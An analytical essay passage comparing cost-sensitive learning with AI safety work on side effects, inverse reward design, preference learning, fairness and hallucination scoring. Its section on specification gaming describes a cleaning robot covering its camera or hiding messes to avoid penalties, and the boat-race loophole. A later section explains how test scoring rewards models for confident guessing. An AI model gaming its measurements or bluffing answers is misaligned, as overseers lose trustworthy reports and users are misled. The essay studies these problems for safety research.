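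Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is practical only on small boards. Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, and a penalty measured against that crash would ignore coffee spilled in the car. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the penalty to language-model agents and adjusted its strength after each outcome to keep the failure rate near a chosen target.

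### Back to an expected cost

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, called the earlier penalties somewhat ad hoc and derived one from a simple assumption. Side effects matter, they argued, because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A broken vase is a loss because nobody can then ask the robot to put flowers in it. At the end of the current task, the agent receives an extra reward of

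β × Σ F(i) × V_i(s),

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is i and V_i(s), a number from 0 to 1, is how well the agent could do that task from state s.

If 1% of possible later tasks need the vase and β is 10, a broken vase costs 10 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.1. The robot went around the vase at the same cost in the earlier example, but here the cost comes from a probability distribution over tasks instead of a guess about missing rows. The 2020 paper treats every possible goal state as equally likely. It also includes a baseline so that the agent does not take food from people to keep it available for later tasks. With the baseline, the agent has the same incentives as under relative reachability when the effects of actions are certain.

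An impact penalty can therefore be written as an expected cost. Cost-sensitive learning provided the formula, and safety researchers supplied a way to set the costs without listing harms. But this method misses some harms. A robot that reads a confidential letter and puts it back receives no penalty, because every later task is as achievable as before.

Researchers also disagree about which baseline to use, and no formula has settled the question. In the 2020 paper's example, a robot opens the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A step-by-step baseline penalizes the robot for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door, so it has no reason to do so. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended comparing the world with one in which the agent had done nothing from the start. But that same baseline made an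 agent put a vase back on a belt. Closing the door and returning the vase both undo an effect of the agent's own action. People want only the door closed, and it is hard to see how a measure of change could distinguish the two cases without some information about what people value.

### A written reward as evidence

Cost-sensitive learning looks more promising for value specification, because it had studied how to estimate someone's costs. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot to cross dirt and grass, and writes a reward that makes it hurry to its target and avoid grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through lava.

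The method assumes that Alice chose a reward that works well where she expected the robot to be. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote for features such as grass and dirt, and let φ̃ be the average amount of each feature that the robot meets in training when it follows them. The probability that her true weights are w is then proportional to

P(w) × exp(k × w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the probability before seeing her reward, w·φ̃ is how good the robot's training behaviour would be if w were true, k reflects how skilled she is at writing rewards, and Z(w) adjusts for how well the other rewards she might have written would have done.

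Suppose the training map has two routes, and Alice can write a reward that leads to either. She writes one that leads over dirt. If she dislikes grass, the dirt route is worth 8 to her and the grass route 6, and if she likes grass the values are reversed. With k at 1, the probability that she would write the dirt reward is

e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁶) = 0.88

if she dislikes grass and 0.12 if she likes it. A robot that started out undecided should now be 88% sure that she dislikes grass. But neither route crosses lava, so she would have written the same reward whether lava cost nothing or 10. The robot's belief about lava stays exactly where it began.

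The robot therefore learns about grass, which Alice had in mind, but rightly remains unsure about lava, which she had not considered. The vase robot could have reasoned the same way if its designer had tested it only in empty rooms.

Uncertainty alone does not change what the robot does if it maximises expected reward, because only the average matters, as with Turney's uncertain costs. If it thinks lava is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, it will treat lava as ordinary ground. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot choose the route with the best result under the least favourable weights it considers plausible. They admitted that such a robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. Amodei and colleagues had suggested instead that the robot start with the belief that random changes are more likely to be bad than good, because people have usually arranged their surroundings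 to suit themselves. A robot with that belief would avoid the lava just by maximising expected reward.

Planning for the worst case also needs a reference point from which to measure each feature. Moving a feature's zero doesn't affect the choice of a robot that maximises expected reward, but it can change the choice of a worst-case planner. If the designer sets all the features of one action to zero, the planner will pick that action unless another is better under every plausible set of weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results with the average features from training. Elkan had found a related fault in the German credit matrix, where the costs were measured from different baselines.

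In the experiments, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava much less often than the literal one. In the hardest version, a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label. Every method did much worse. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to infer what Alice wanted from terrain already reduced to labels. A cost matrix for this classifier would have had three rows and three columns, with no entry for lava, however heavily Alice penalized confusing grass with a target.

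### Estimating costs in 2001 and 2017

*Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown*, the 2001 paper by Zadrozny and Elkan, follows a similar series of steps for a charity that wants to know whom to write to:

| Step | Unknown donations, 2001 | Inverse reward design, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | How much each person would give | How much each feature of the world matters |
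| Evidence | The amounts that past donors gave | The reward that the designer wrote |
| Why it can mislead | People who gave nothing left no amounts | The designer had only the training environment in mind |
| Correction | Model who gives, and adjust the estimated amounts | Model how designers choose rewards, and stay unsure about whatever made no difference in training |
| Decision | Write if the expected gift exceeds the cost of the letter | Take the route with the best worst case |

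In both cases, the evidence comes from an unrepresentative set of situations, and the remedy is to model how that evidence arose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could have cited the earlier work as a precedent. None of their 24 references is about unequal error costs, and they assign no costs to prediction errors, so the grade is "absent".

The charity's records contain the quantity it cares about, at least for some people, because a $20 donation is worth $20 to it. Alice's reward is only her attempt to describe what she wants, and the robot never observes the true value of anything. The charity can also use what it knows about donors to make predictions about similar people, whereas nothing on Alice's training map resembles lava.

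In the follow-up paper *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments to give the robot better evidence of what they want. The robot combines these rewards, treating each as a separate observation. This reduced the designers' work and improved the robot's performance. Using several environments also makes it more likely that a designer will have considered one with lava.

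Cost-sensitive learning and preference learning are the same subject in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), which uses the decision threshold in reverse to learn how a person weighs two errors from the choices they make. Suppose a doctor orders more tests for a patient with a 5% chance of cancer but not for one with a 1% chance. The doctor's threshold lies between the two, so the doctor must consider a miss at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm but less than 99 times as bad. Decisions about patients who were certainly ill or healthy would have revealed nothing about this ratio.

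### When the system can change its score

Of these problems, specification gaming is the hardest to express in a cost matrix. Zadrozny (2005) explained in *One-Benefit Learning* that a cost-sensitive classifier minimises its expected cost over cases from a fixed distribution. The classifier cannot change which cases arrive or what their true classes are.

The cleaning robot breaks both assumptions. Suppose it gets a penalty of 1 for each mess its camera sees at the end of the day, and the office has eight messes. The effort of cleaning them all adds a penalty of 0.8, while the effort of covering the lens adds only 0.05, so the robot covers the lens. Raising the penalty to 1,000 per mess makes no difference, because the covered camera sees none. The designer could add a penalty for covering the lens, but Amodei and colleagues also imagined the robot hiding messes under something it can't see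 through, or hiding from people who might point out new ones. Each new row in the matrix rules out only one trick, and a capable robot will look for another.

Expected cost can still express what the designer wants. If the cost matrix counted every mess actually on the floor, covering the lens would have an expected cost of 8.05 and cleaning would have one of 0.8. But it is hard to base the cost on the actual floor when the only measurement comes through the camera. A scan reader does not face this problem as long as someone else establishes who has cancer.

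Work on cost-sensitive learning had come close to the problem of specification gaming. Turney considered a factory with the rule that when sensor A gives a high reading, the yield of a product goes up, and noted that people might want to use such a rule to control the process as well as predict it. This works only if the rule is causal. Someone who held a flame to the sensor would get a high reading but no more product. Turney mentioned this condition but was interested in the costs of adjusting the process and of failed adjustments. As early as 1991, *Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Classification and Control* had combined cost-sensitive learning with reinforcement learning to train a robot to use its sensors economically. Using a sensor had a cost, so the robot learned to do it less. Specification gaming calls for some protection against misusing a sensor, which a cost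 on using it does not provide.

Inverse reward design helps with one kind of gaming. In another test, two sets of sensors agreed about every square in training, but on the test map lava registered as grass on one set and as a target on the other. The robot could not tell which set Alice had meant to reward, so it went to a square that both identified as a target. But Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the method assumes the written reward is right for the training environment. In OpenAI's boat race, the loophole was present during training. A robot using inverse reward design would treat the boat's circling as evidence of what the designers wanted, because their reward had produced it.

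### The case for each side

A defender of the safety writers could argue that Elkan's paper takes the costs as known ("Given a specification of costs") and explains how to use them well, while the safety writers were asking how anyone could obtain a complete and correct specification. Varshney and Alemzadeh had noted that a surgical robot has too many possible outcomes for people to assign a cost to each. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had explained why contracts always have gaps, and an agent that searches for high scores is likely to find such gaps. On this view, the old theory assumed the hard part was already done, and citing Elkan would have acknowledged earlier work without helping to solve the problem.

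A defender of cost-sensitive learning can reply that a fixed, known cost matrix is only the field's simplest case. By 2001 researchers were estimating unknown costs that varied from case to case, and Provost and Fawcett had dealt with costs that people could not agree on. Suppose one doctor thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and another thinks it is 80 times as bad. The first should treat patients whose chance of disease is above about 4.8%, and the second should treat those above about 1.2%. They disagree only about patients between those figures, so the clinic can decide every other case without settling the argument. Designers of impact penalties could have used the same approach to find out which of a robot's choices depend on the penalty's weight, β or λ.

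Zadrozny also went beyond the charity example and studied data that record the benefit of only one action per case, such as the treatment a doctor gave. The method's guarantee requires that every action had some chance of being tried on every kind of case. If an action was never tried on some kind of case, the method learns never to choose it there. A delivery robot using this method would not walk through a vase if no earlier robot had done so, but it would never try anything else new either. This caution depends on measuring benefits, with zero as the lowest value. If the method measured costs and gave untried actions a zero, they would appear to cost nothing, as the vase did.

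The reply is strongest on value specification, where the older methods address part of the problem. *Between accurate prediction and poor decision making* (2023) still had to remind readers that the costs of errors, like their probabilities, usually need estimating. The reply is weaker on side effects, because all of these methods estimate the cost of outcomes that someone has already named. It is weakest on specification gaming.

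Several parts of cost-sensitive learning transfer to the safety problems:

- Expected-cost arithmetic applies to an unlisted harm as soon as the agent has a rough probability and a rough cost for it.
- Methods that correct for unrepresentative evidence suit rewards that designers wrote with only a few situations in mind.
- The decision threshold can tell an agent when to ask a person, and its reverse can reveal how that person weighs two errors, provided the probabilities are sound.
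- Elkan's advice to measure everything from one baseline applies to reward functions, especially when an agent plans for the worst case.
- Provost and Fawcett's approach can separate the choices that depend on a disputed cost from those that do not.

Other parts do not transfer:

- A fixed list of classes has no entry for lava, and changing the existing entries does not create one.
- A fixed distribution of cases does not describe an agent whose actions determine what it meets next.
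- A cost matrix offers no protection when the system can alter the measurement that decides what it pays.
- Estimating costs from past outcomes comes too late for a harm that must not happen even once.

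## What did the choice of sources shape?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) documents one effect of the early safety writers' choice of sources. Christiano and his colleagues wanted to train agents for tasks such as scrambling an egg, for which nobody knows how to write a good reward function. They wrote that this difficulty underlay recent concerns about AI systems whose objectives don't match human values, and cited Bostrom, Russell and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Christiano and Dario Amodei had helped write.

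Their method learns a reward from human choices. As the agent tries things out, a person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to assign rewards that fit these choices, and the agent trains on the predicted reward while more comparisons come in. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. Variants of this method have since become a standard step in training chatbots.

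Safety writing motivated this work but supplied little of the technique. Christiano and colleagues followed the basic approach of earlier research on reinforcement learning from preferences, and their formula for comparisons goes back to a 1952 statistical model. They did point out that their method could count as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had described, with a human who can only state preferences. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for extending the method, cited both their 2017 paper and Dewey's "Learning What to Value", so its citations connect early arguments about reward to later work on learned rewards.

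The effect of omitting cost-sensitive learning is much harder to show, because that means guessing what would have happened otherwise. The formula for learning from comparisons is a good place to look, since anyone familiar with cost-sensitive learning would have had an obvious question about it.

### Cushions and toddlers

Let r(A) be the total reward that the predictor gives to clip A. The method assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability

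P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. Training then minimises

loss = −Σ [μ_A × log P(A over B) + μ_B × log P(B over A)],

where the sum runs over all the compared pairs. If the person chose A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0, and if the person thought the clips equally good, both are 1/2.

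Fitting the predictor is therefore an ordinary classification problem, in which the program takes two clips and predicts which one the person will choose. The loss does not depend on how much the choice matters.

Suppose people compare pairs of clips of a household robot. In some pairs, the robot leaves a cushion straight in one clip and crooked in the other. In others, it walks around a toddler in one clip and knocks the toddler over in the other. An untrained predictor gives both clips in a pair the same reward, so each comparison adds log 2, or 0.69, to the loss and has an equally strong effect on the predictor. If people choose the straight cushion and the unharmed toddler 99 times in 100 each, the best-fitting difference in reward is log 99, about 4.6, for both. The differences are equal because the formula uses how consistently people choose to estimate how much they care.

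A robot trained on these rewards would take almost any risk of hitting the toddler to straighten a cushion. More comparisons of the same kind would not help much. Suppose people also compare a clip showing a straight cushion and an injured toddler with one showing a crooked cushion and a safe toddler, and choose the second 99 times in 100. If the rewards for the cushion and the toddler add up, and there are equally many comparisons of each kind, the best fit makes the injury exactly twice as bad as the crooked cushion, so the robot would still accept a risk of up to 50% of injuring the toddler to straighten the cushion.

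An engineer who knew cost-sensitive learning might multiply the loss by 1,000 for every comparison that involves the toddler. In this example, the injury then comes out about 49 times as bad as the crooked cushion. That is an improvement, but it comes from fitting the cushion comparisons badly, with the predictor giving people only a 52% chance of choosing the straight cushion. If the cushion and the toddler never appeared in the same comparison, the weight would change nothing, because it would multiply the loss for the 99 choices and the one exception equally. Weighting a comparison makes the predictor avoid mistakes on it, but doesn't give the agent a measure of how bad an injury is.

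That requires people to say how strongly they prefer one option to another. When Meta trained its Llama 2 chatbots in 2023, it asked people to grade how much better the chosen answer was, and it used a loss function that favored a larger difference in reward when the grade was higher. These grades still don't distinguish trivial differences from dangerous ones if both can earn the top grade. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of asking about gambles would avoid that problem, for example by asking what risk to the toddler people would accept to get a straight cushion. Choosing between short clips doesn't answer such a question, because each clip shows only one outcome.

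The method also picks its questions without regard to stakes. Christiano and colleagues trained several predictors and asked people about the pairs on which these disagreed most. Suppose ten predictors split five to five over a cushion and nine to one over which of two paths past the toddler is safer. The method would select the cushion question. But if a wrong guess has a cost of 1 for the cushion and 1,000 for the toddler, and each predictor's vote counts as a 10% chance, going with the majority has an expected cost of 0.5 for the cushion and 100 for the toddler. Christiano and colleagues called their approach crude and found that it made performance worse on some tasks. Ideally, they would have chosen questions by the expected value of the information, which takes stakes into account, but they left this for later work.

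There is little reason to blame these gaps on what the safety writers read. Christiano and colleagues had considered asking for numerical scores, which would have recorded strength of preference, but found that comparisons were easier for people in some domains and just as useful for learning. Their agents played Atari games and moved simulated robots, so no mistake was dangerous. Knowing Elkan's work earlier might have prompted someone to ask about stakes sooner, but there is no evidence that it would have changed the method.

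### How fairness researchers used error costs

In the same years, researchers in algorithmic fairness dealt with a similar problem. A classifier trained for accuracy may discriminate because its objective doesn't account for discrimination. Some of these researchers did build on cost-sensitive learning.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turned a fairness requirement into a series of cost-sensitive problems. Alekh Agarwal and John Langford, two of the five people who wrote it, had also worked on *Taming the Monster*, the bandit paper that Amodei and colleagues cited.

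One requirement they considered is demographic parity, which means that the classifier says "yes" equally often in every group. Suppose a bank wants to approve the same share of applicants from group A, which makes up 20% of the total, and group B, which makes up the other 80%. The program first trains an ordinary classifier, finds that it approves too few people in group A, and changes the costs. For everyone in group a, it adds

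λ_a / p_a − Σ λ

to the cost of approval, where p_a is the group's share of the applicants, λ_a is a number that the program adjusts as it goes along, and the sum runs over all groups. With λ at −0.1 for group A and 0 for group B, approval becomes cheaper by 0.4 in group A and dearer by 0.1 in group B:

| Applicant | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | −0.4 | 1 |
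| Group A, would default | 0.6 | 0 |
| Group B, would repay | 0.1 | 1 |
| Group B, would default | 1.1 | 0 |

Without the adjustment, the bank would approve anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. If the classifier can see an applicant's group, Elkan's algebra now gives a threshold of 30% for group A and 55% for group B.

The program trains a new classifier on these costs, compares the approval rates again, and changes λ in whichever direction reduces the remaining gap. Agarwal and colleagues described this as a game in which one player picks the classifier and the other raises the penalty for violating the requirement. The program stops when neither player can gain much by changing its choice. The result is a mixture of all the classifiers trained along the way, and the program picks one of them at random for each decision. Agarwal and colleagues proved that this mixture has close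 to the lowest error that any mixture can achieve while meeting the requirement. How close depends on the amounts of data and computation. Any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples can train the classifiers.

The method generally matched or beat three earlier methods on four data sets, which were used to predict people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, whether law students would pass the bar exam, and who had a prestigious job. Most of the methods greatly reduced disparities without losing much accuracy, although accuracy fell more on the Dutch census data used for the job predictions.

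Agarwal and colleagues do not cite Elkan, but they cite a 1999 paper on AdaCost, which adapts a popular training method to unequal costs, and a 2005 paper co-written by Bianca Zadrozny on converting one learning problem into another. Their paper is therefore graded "cited" by the standard used for the safety texts.

### What fairness costs

*The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) cites Elkan directly and shows that some common fairness measures are closely related to cost-sensitive errors.

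The idea is to treat a hiring decision as a guess about the candidate's group. If a company hires mostly men, "hired" is a good guess that someone is a man. The fairer the company, the worse the guess. The American four-fifths rule, for instance, asks that women's hiring rate be at least 80% of men's. Menon and Williamson's result implies that a company satisfies the rule exactly when

4/9 × (share of men rejected) + 5/9 × (share of women hired) ≥ 4/9.

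The left side is the cost of using the hiring decision to guess who is a man. If the company hires 50% of men and 40% of women, the left side is exactly 4/9, so the company just passes. If it hires 50% of men but only 30% of women, the left side is about 0.39, so the company fails.

With fairness in this form, they could work out the best decision rule. Let η be the probability that a candidate will do well in the job and g the probability that the candidate is a man, given the application. For demographic parity, the company should hire when

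η > c + λ × (g − k),

where c is the ordinary threshold, λ sets the importance of fairness, and k is a cost setting for the guess about the group. Suppose c and k are both 0.5 and λ is 0.2. A candidate whose application looks 90% likely to come from a man needs at least a 58% chance of doing well, and one whose application looks 10% likely to come from a man needs 42%. So the rule works even when the company doesn't know the candidate's sex at the time of the decision, as long as it can estimate g.

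Menon and Williamson then calculated how much performance a company has to give up for a given level of fairness. The company loses nothing if the best unconstrained classifier already reaches that level. Otherwise, the loss depends on which decisions have to change. Rejecting someone with a 55% chance of doing well, whom the company would otherwise have hired, raises the chance of a mistake from 45% to 55%. If the company has to change decisions like this for 10% of the candidates, it makes one more mistake per 100 candidates. If those candidates instead had a 90% chance of doing well, it would make eight more. The company therefore loses more performance when the predictions of job performance and of group membership line up than when they disagree.

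For fairness measures that are equivalent to a cost-sensitive error, they also proved that each further step towards fairness reduces predictive performance by at least as much as the one before. They stressed that this trade-off comes from the problem rather than any particular algorithm. Some of their experiments used the German credit data whose cost matrix Elkan had criticised, with age over 25 as the sensitive feature. Their decision rule was competitive with an existing method, and at high levels of fairness its error rate, averaged over the two kinds of error, was lower.

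Researchers kept building on this connection. *Fair Regression* (2019) extended the approach to programs that predict a number instead of a class. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) proved that a cost-sensitive classifier whose costs vary from person to person can give the best fair decisions for several sensitive features at once.

Fairness researchers therefore got working algorithms, proofs about them and a way to calculate the tradeoff a requirement imposes, but no measure of harm. The program lowered the cost of approval for group A by 0.4 because that figure closed the gap in approval rates. The figure doesn't measure how much a refusal hurts anyone. An applicant from group A with a 30% chance of repaying now gets a loan, but the cost table has no entry for the effect of a default on the borrower.

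Someone must also choose a fairness definition before using these methods. Agarwal and colleagues could not express some definitions in their framework, including calibration, and their method guarantees nothing if a designer imposes definitions that contradict each other. Training requires data on the protected characteristic, such as race, which a bank may not have.

Safety writers cannot be excused on the grounds that cost-sensitive learning had been forgotten by 2018, since Agarwal and colleagues used it for fairness in a paper at one of the largest machine-learning conferences. But fairness was easier to fit into a cost matrix, because a bank can count how many people it approves in each group and a classifier has only two answers to choose from. A designer trying to prevent side effects has nothing to count if they forgot about vases. The fairness work is therefore better evidence that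 safety researchers missed something in classification and learned rewards than that they missed a solution to side effects.

### How separate are the fields?

Safety research's neglect of cost-sensitive learning would be less surprising if the field were generally isolated from other research. A few studies have tried to map the field, but none covers its connection to cost-sensitive learning.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, selected from 2,783 search results in November 2023. They mapped which terms appear together in titles and abstracts and found four clusters: people and society, safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning (mainly classification), and attacks that fool a model with altered inputs. The separation of reinforcement learning from classification fits the pattern in the early safety texts, but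 terms that appear together don't show who cites whom.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's selection also makes cost-sensitive learning hard to find. Their database search returned only papers with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords, and they left out papers specific to one application. A paper on the costs of missed cancers could fail both tests. But they also left out discussions on forums such as LessWrong, where much of the early safety writing appeared. The largest group of papers in their sample deals with noisy data and outliers, so their version of AI safety is much closer to ordinary machine learning than Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's.

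They also describe work on constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent maximises its reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. A common way to train such an agent is to raise the penalty on that cost until the agent stays within the limit. Agarwal and colleagues used much the same method for fairness. Safety researchers could therefore get at least one of the relevant tools from reinforcement learning and control theory, which weakens the case that their choice of sources greatly limited them.

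*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), by Roytburg and Miller, is about a different divide, between AI safety and AI ethics research. Fairness belongs mostly to ethics, so a gap between the two fields would have made it harder for safety researchers to come across cost-sensitive methods in fairness research. Roytburg and Miller selected papers by keyword and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each paper's main contribution as ethics or safety.

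*Whose Safety?* (2026) compared its own labels for 4,317 papers with Roytburg and Miller's. It agreed with 81.1% of their 2,091 ethics labels. Of the 1,882 papers they had labelled as safety, it put only 27.3% under safety, with 32.1% under general machine learning, 31.0% under reliability and 9.6% under ethics. The safety labels differed mainly because Roytburg and Miller used a broad definition of safety that includes robustness and verification. Agreement was 96.6% for papers at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, but 37.3% at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Any figure for the distance between safety and neighbouring fields therefore depends heavily on which papers count as safety.

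*AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey by Ji and colleagues, divides methods for building aligned systems into learning from feedback and learning under distribution shift, and then covers assurance and governance. Learning from feedback includes the line of work that Christiano and colleagues started. Unequal error costs are not one of the survey's main divisions, though they could fit under learning from feedback or assurance. The grade is "open" because only the full reference list would show whether the survey cites work on cost-sensitive learning.

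### When people cannot compare

Some critics see a deeper problem than the choice between rewards and error costs. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against treating human preferences as the foundation of alignment. They criticise what they call the "preferentist" view, that preferences adequately describe what people value and that a good AI system is one that satisfies them. One of their objections is that a utility function puts every outcome on a single scale, while some human values may have no common measure.

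Von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom assumes that people can compare any two options. Christiano and colleagues did not impose this on the people comparing their clips, and let them answer that they were unable to choose. The program then dropped that pair from the training data, but the reward predictor still assigns every clip a number, so it ranks the two clips anyway.

Suppose one clip shows an elderly man climbing the stairs alone and another shows a household assistant stopping him. If his daughter says she cannot compare them, because one protects his independence and the other his safety, her answer has no effect, and the predictor will still rank the clips using what it learned from easier cases. A cost matrix would have the same fault, because someone would have to enter one number for his lost independence and another for a fall. Safety writers would have faced the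 same objection if they had read Elkan instead of the economists, since both took the single scale from decision theory.

A defender of preferences can reply that the assistant has to decide whether to stop the man. If it stops him whenever his chance of falling is above 2%, it is acting as if a fall were 49 times as bad as an unnecessary interruption, whether or not anyone chose that figure. Writing the number down at least lets his family object to it. Defenders of the approach also acknowledge its difficulties. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* credits Russell's 2019 book with raising several of them, including preferences that change and preferences for harming others.

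The reply is right that a system which acts cannot avoid trade-offs, but this doesn't show that the numbers should come from people's preferences or be the same everywhere. The man might accept a 2% risk of falling on his own stairs and refuse it on an icy pavement, more because of what each activity means to him than because of how bad a fall would be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align AI systems with standards that suit each system's social role and that the people affected could agree on. A household assistant, for example, might be expected to warn the man about the stairs but not block his way. Someone would still have to decide how likely a fall must be before the assistant speaks up, and a decision threshold is a reasonable tool for that.

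## Does writing human priorities into the loss function work?

Passing over cost-sensitive learning mattered more if stating the costs of errors makes AI systems behave as people want. Researchers have since tested this on medical scans, factual questions and chatbots. Stating the costs usually helped, but the results depended on whether engineers applied them during training or afterwards.

### Pneumonia, cats and maple trees

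Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that the intuitive "aligned learning premise", as they call it, failed in both of the applications they tried. Under this premise, if doctors consider a missed case of pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm, engineers should train a scan reader on a loss that penalises misses 99 times as heavily.

They used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with a single disease or with "no finding". They trained one version of a 121-layer neural network on a loss that gave pneumonia 99 times the weight of any other class. They trained another version on the ordinary loss and put the weights in afterwards, by adjusting its predictions. With only two classes, a predicted probability q of pneumonia becomes

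99q / (99q + 1 − q),

so a 5% chance turns into 84%. Calling everything above 50% pneumonia is then the same as using a threshold of 1% on the original probabilities.

Autor and colleagues did the same with three other findings on the X-rays, and with weights that compensated for each disease's rarity. They also tried a different kind of network, a vision transformer, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small labelled pictures, putting the extra weight on cats and maple trees, the hardest classes to recognise. They trained every version five times and compared the averages on pictures kept back for testing. Better results have a lower weighted loss or a higher utility of the final labels, where utility gives most credit for getting the emphasised class right.

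| Emphasised class | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights afterwards | Utility, weights in training | Utility, weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All diseases, weighted by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
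| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

The network trained with weights had a higher weighted loss than the other method every time, even though it was trained to minimise exactly that loss. Except for infiltration, its best run was worse than the other method's worst run. The final labels differed much less, so a hospital that needs only a yes or no would often notice no difference. Utility rose by almost 6% for pneumonia, but it didn't change for an enlarged heart or infiltration and barely changed for cats.

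The costs themselves were still useful. When Autor and colleagues left the weights out altogether, the pneumonia network did worse than when they used the weights in training.

### Less to gain from learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result with the economics of incentives. A classifier has to learn what the pictures show and then choose a label, and the loss function sets the reward for both. Heavy weights in the loss function lead to the right choices, but they can reduce the reward for learning, because a network can already score well by answering "pneumonia" nearly every time.

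Suppose a network can tell only that each patient in some group has a 50% chance of pneumonia. Learning to recognise a certain shadow would let it split the group into two halves, one with a 20% chance and one with an 80% chance. This would reduce the ordinary loss for the group by 28%, but the weighted loss by only 15%, because the best prediction under the weighted loss was already 99% and moves only to 96% for the lower-risk half and 99.7% for the higher-risk half.

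The argument resembles Holmström and Milgrom's about the teacher's bonus, although Autor and colleagues do not cite that work.

The argument is less convincing for patients who are probably healthy. Suppose a group's average chance of pneumonia is 1%, and the network could split the group into halves with chances of 0.2% and 1.8%. Learning this split reduces the ordinary loss by 7% and the weighted loss by 15%, so here the weights increase the benefit of learning it. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern can reverse at extreme probabilities. The exception is awkward because only about 0.3% of their training pictures showed pneumonia, and the decision changes at a 1% chance.

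A simpler cause may be that pneumonia was rare in the training data. The training set had only about 190 pictures of it, and the network trained on 16 pictures at a time. About 20 batches out of 21 would contain no pneumonia, and then a single picture with an enormous weight would pull the network sharply in one direction. But this can't fully explain the result, because the largest percentage gap was for cats, which are as common as every other class in CIFAR-10. The experiments show fairly clearly that weighted training did worse, but the reason is much less clear.

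### Old advice with a new reason

Elkan had recommended the same procedure in 2001, because rebalancing the data made little difference to the methods then in use. According to Autor and colleagues, a 2022 comparison by Toon Vanderschueren and others also found that including costs in the final decision mattered more than the stage at which engineers introduced them. Autor and colleagues add evidence that putting costs into training can do harm. Three of them had earlier studied pneumonia as a yes-or-no question and found only small effects, so the team suspects that the harm grows with the number of classes.

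Applying costs afterwards also makes them easier to change. If the doctors decide that a miss is only 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital can change one number and keep the network. A network trained with the old weights in its loss would need retraining, or at least a correction to its outputs. Autor and colleagues derive such a correction, which divides each prediction by its class weight and rescales the results to add up to 1. This recovers the network's original probabilities, but not anything the network failed to learn.

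The four economists who brought the cost-sensitive learning and AI safety literatures together cite work from both. Their references include Elkan, Domingos, Maloof and the 2000 workshop on cost-sensitive learning, as well as Bostrom, Russell, and Amodei and colleagues, so the grade is "cited". They describe weighted training as a "standard alignment practice", which is a little generous. It is standard in machine learning, where it is called reweighting, but the early safety writers hardly used it. If those writers had applied the idea in its most obvious form, by putting the costs into the loss, they might have made some classifiers slightly worse.

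### What a wrong answer should cost

Most tests of factual knowledge score language models much more crudely, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly has an expected score of 0.05 if it guesses and 0 if it answers "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring is one reason models state falsehoods so confidently. Developers choose models and training methods partly by test scores, so they end up selecting for guessing.

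Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still score that answer below a fair one with made-up details.

They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and scoring it as follows:

- 1 for a right answer
- 0 for "I don't know"
- −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer

If the model's chance of being right is q, answering has a positive expected score when

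q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − t gives q × (1 − t) > (1 − q) × t. The term q × t appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

q > t.

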